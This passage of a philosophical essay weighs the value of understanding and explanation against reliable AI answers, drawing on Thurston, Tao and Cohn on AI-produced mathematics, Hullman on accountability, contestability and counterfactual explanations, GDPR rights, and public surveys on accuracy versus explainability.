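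Goldman and Olsson say this advantage exists only if similar problems come up again, the driver still has the system and is inclined to use it, and a system that is reliable on one problem is usually reliable on similar ones. The last condition can fail under distribution shift. So their reply is good, but it brings us back to whether the tool will keep working. If we assume it will, a driver who understands the navigation system gets to Larissa no more often than one who doesn't.

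Zagzebski's own answer was that a person who knows something deserves credit for getting it right. This may explain why we admire someone who finds a proof more than someone who looks it up. But a patient doesn't need credit for a diagnosis, so people who think reasons matter even when answers are reliable usually give a different argument.

### Understanding

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof was controversial. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about it. He compared them to someone who prints out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realizes that a list wasn't really what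 they wanted. He thought that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

Thurston used the derivative, which measures how fast one quantity changes with another, to illustrate what he meant by understanding. People can think of the derivative as the slope of a graph, a speed, or the best straight-line approximation to a curve. These ideas largely disappear in a precise formal definition. A proof assistant needs only that definition, but a student who knows nothing else about the derivative may not see how it relates to a moving car's speed.

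Terence Tao has used this view to explain why many mathematicians are unhappy about AI systems that solve their problems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) lists several aims of mathematics, such as solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world and training students. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, because people who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a method, which they then taught. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair proxy for the rest. Tao expects the proxy to fail once AI companies aim for it directly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. In his October 2026 lecture, Tao called problem solving "only a proxy for more valuable long-term goals". He and 24 other Fields medalists had made much the same complaint in September, in a declaration called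 *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026).

After somebody finds a solution, Tao wants mathematicians to verify it, explain it clearly, then absorb it into their own work and finally give it a place in the textbooks. He suggests people shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear expert-level talk about it, and he regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. He also thinks an explanation can be too smooth. Human writers tend to slow down or apologize when they struggle with a step, which shows readers where the difficulty is, but AI writing may make every step look equally easy.

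The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a good test of these views. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that the conjecture is now known to be true, but that the person who released the proof says he doesn't fully understand it. The essay calls this gap an "understanding debt" and argues that nobody can apply the method to another problem without knowing why it works. Three days after the proof passed its checks, three mathematicians proposed collaborating on a version that people can read.

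Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, goes so far as to say that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". That is too strong for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had already proved many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976, for example, that if it is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a large number *x* is off by less than

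√*x* × ln *x* ÷ (8π).

For *x* = 10²⁰, the bound is about 18 billion, out of roughly 2.2 billion billion primes. Anyone can now use it unconditionally, and it is just as accurate for someone who can't follow the proof.

Cohn's better argument is that people often don't know which question to ask. Someone from outside mathematics who poses a mathematical problem has probably not posed the one whose answer would help most, and finding that problem takes understanding on both sides. Measures of reliability would not count a correct answer to the wrong question as a failure. Still, this argument makes understanding valuable as a means to better results, and AI systems might eventually become good at working out what people need. They might also reuse a method from one problem on another without any human understanding it.

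*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced an opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made the actual proof important. They could have done so, but Cohn points out that mathematicians get less credit for explaining a discovery than for making it, so fewer might have tried.

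Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Thurston wrote his essay in response to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn. They replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that someone as gifted as Thurston should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. *As Thurston Says* contrasts his much-quoted essay with the very different views of mathematics held by equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers in their work.

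AI can also provide more than a bare answer. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) made 31 comparisons between human and AI texts about the same problems, drawing on 58 papers by people. The AI texts put more emphasis on settling the problem than the human texts did, but also more on connecting ideas from different fields. The study compared what the texts emphasize, which may differ from what readers learn from them.

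In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) had a computer search for better ways to detect ripples in space with laser light. They published 50 designs that did better in simulations than the best human plans, but they didn't understand all of them. One design sends the light around an extra ring, three kilometres long, before it reaches the sensor. The ring looked pointless until they connected it with a decades-old Russian idea for reducing quantum noise.

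In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn and colleagues adopt a test of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Scientists understand a theory if they can recognize its typical consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone who understands the ring in this sense could guess which other instruments would benefit from one, while someone with only the blueprint would have to run a new search for each. Krenn does not oppose such searches, and he expects scientists to spend more of their time working out why the machines' solutions work.

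People may also think they understand when they don't. Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less", and that scientists may not notice because the tools make them overestimate their understanding. If so, scientists can't rely on their own sense of whether using AI has reduced their understanding.

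People who value understanding can still use AI for some tasks. According to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*, Tao advised students at Harvard to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose to get a job done. He uses AI for most of his programming and literature searches but does the mathematics himself.

### Who answers for a claim

Jessica Hullman thinks that defenders of understanding weaken their case when they describe it as a state of mind. Understanding then looks like a luxury next to a cure or a proof, and people who care mainly about results can dismiss it as nostalgia or gatekeeping. Hullman is more concerned with accountability, by which she means being able to say what a claim rests on and to answer for it when someone challenges it. She mentions research papers whose human authors seem unlikely to understand them, which leaves nobody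 to consult if the claims fail.

Hullman traces the opposing view to the "value-free ideal", which holds that scientists should judge claims by the evidence alone, leaving out ethical and social values. If the right procedures are enough to establish a truth, it shouldn't matter who asserts it. She says that most philosophers of science came to reject this ideal only in the last few decades, and that it still shapes how people talk about AI.

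Her opponents ask why anyone should have to answer for a claim once it has been verified. This is a good question about a theorem that has passed a sound checker, since there is little left to challenge except whether the formal statement means what people think it means. But a tool that makes ten million decisions a year and gets 99.9% of them right still makes 10,000 mistakes, and the people affected need somebody to turn to.

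This person doesn't necessarily have to understand the tool. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A hospital or an AI company could accept the same duty without being able to explain any of the tool's diagnoses. Strict liability is probably the best reply to Hullman because it compensates injured people and gives companies a reason to prevent mistakes.

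But paying for a mistake doesn't reveal what else is wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts, all affected by the same sign error. Someone who knows what a mistaken claim was based on can work out which other claims are undermined and warn the people who relied on them. Hullman's kind of accountability is therefore most useful where people build on one another's results, as in science. It matters less for an invoice program, where people can correct each mistake separately.

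### Reasons for the people affected

When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person may want to know how the program reached its decision or why the decision is right. These can be different questions. Suppose a program recommends home dialysis for a kidney patient because of her postcode. Learning this won't help her decide. Home treatment is right for her because she lives two hours from the clinic, would have to go there three times a week and wants to keep her job.

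Some philosophers conclude that people need to know the reasons that make a decision right, whether or not the program used them. Explanations would then be much easier to provide, because a second program could supply the reasons without anyone examining how the first one works. This view is convincing in the kidney patient's case, because she can compare the reasons with her own life and reject the advice if they don't fit.

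This argument is less convincing for the loan. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that her debts are too high, which would be a good reason to refuse her, but lends to people with the same debts who live in richer areas. She can't tell from the stated reason that the bank has treated her unfairly. An auditor could find out by comparing many decisions, again without looking inside the program, but she can't do that herself.

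Huang and Grote define contestability as giving such a person information she can use as a basis for demanding that somebody revoke a decision. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. "You would have got an interview with one more internship" is useful for recourse. "You would have got an interview if you were white" gives her no useful advice, but it is an excellent reason to challenge the decision.

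Both sentences are counterfactual explanations, which say how the output would change if the input were different. A company can produce them by running the program again with altered inputs, so it doesn't need to know the mechanism. The difficulty is deciding which ones to give. Huang and Grote point out that an applicant might be rejected if she were white and if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination on *n* characteristics, even if each has only one alternative, someone has to test

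2ⁿ − 1

combinations. That is three for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. A company that chooses which explanations to give could also leave out the embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after he did badly on personality tests. To contest the rejections, he needed to know that better test results would have got him an interview. But he also had to show that his bipolar disorder explained the results and that it didn't affect his work, and no information about the program could establish that. If the program had received the wrong data about him, a copy of the data would have been more useful than any counterfactual.

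The law gives some people a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, limits fully automated decisions with serious effects. Where it allows them based on a contract or consent, people have the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation for certain high-risk uses.

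In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, and the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The European ruling requires an explanation of how the decision was made, so an invented justification wouldn't satisfy it, however sensible it sounded. But neither the Act nor the ruling requires anyone to understand every step inside the program.

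### What people choose when they can't have both

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with a total of 2,475 people. Participants wanted to be able to understand AI decisions, especially when the stakes were high or the decision was about something scarce. But when an AI system could be made more understandable only by making it less accurate, they prioritized accuracy, even in those situations.

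The type of decision also matters. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 people. The jurors heard from experts over several days, then weighed accuracy against explainability in four areas. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important in recruitment and criminal justice. This is reasonable if patients mainly want to get well, while defendants also want a chance to reply.

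A larger survey seems to point the other way. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed about 4,000 adults in Britain. Only 10% said the most accurate decision was more important than an explanation. 48% wanted an explanation always or sometimes, even if it made the decision less accurate, and 31% said humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

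The question in the British survey was general and offered a human decision-maker as an alternative, which helps to explain why so few people chose accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues described particular decisions and what was at stake, so their results are probably the better guide to what people would accept from a hospital. The British survey is better evidence of what people want from AI in general. All three studies took place before most people had much experience with current AI models, so opinions may have changed.

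### Experts who can't explain, and the cost of waiting

People who put results first also object that this asks more of machines than of human experts. Thurston wrote that people can sense something without knowing where the feeling comes from, and that he worked hard to listen to such intuitions. The reasons people do give may be wrong. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

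This objection is strong against anyone who demands a faithful account of an AI model's mechanism but accepts whatever a doctor says. It is weaker against people who want reasons they can examine and challenge. A judge's written reasons may not describe what went on in the judge's head, but a higher court can overturn them, and lawyers can ask for the same treatment in the next case. An AI system's reasons could serve the same purpose if somebody held its users to them.

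Waiting for an explanation can also lead to deaths, as the slow acceptance of Semmelweis's hand-washing did. Such a delay is hard to justify when good trials have already shown that the treatment works and is safe. Scientists can study the mechanism while patients take the drug, as they did with aspirin. But for someone who has lost a job or a loan because of a program, an explanation that arrives years later may be too late to help.
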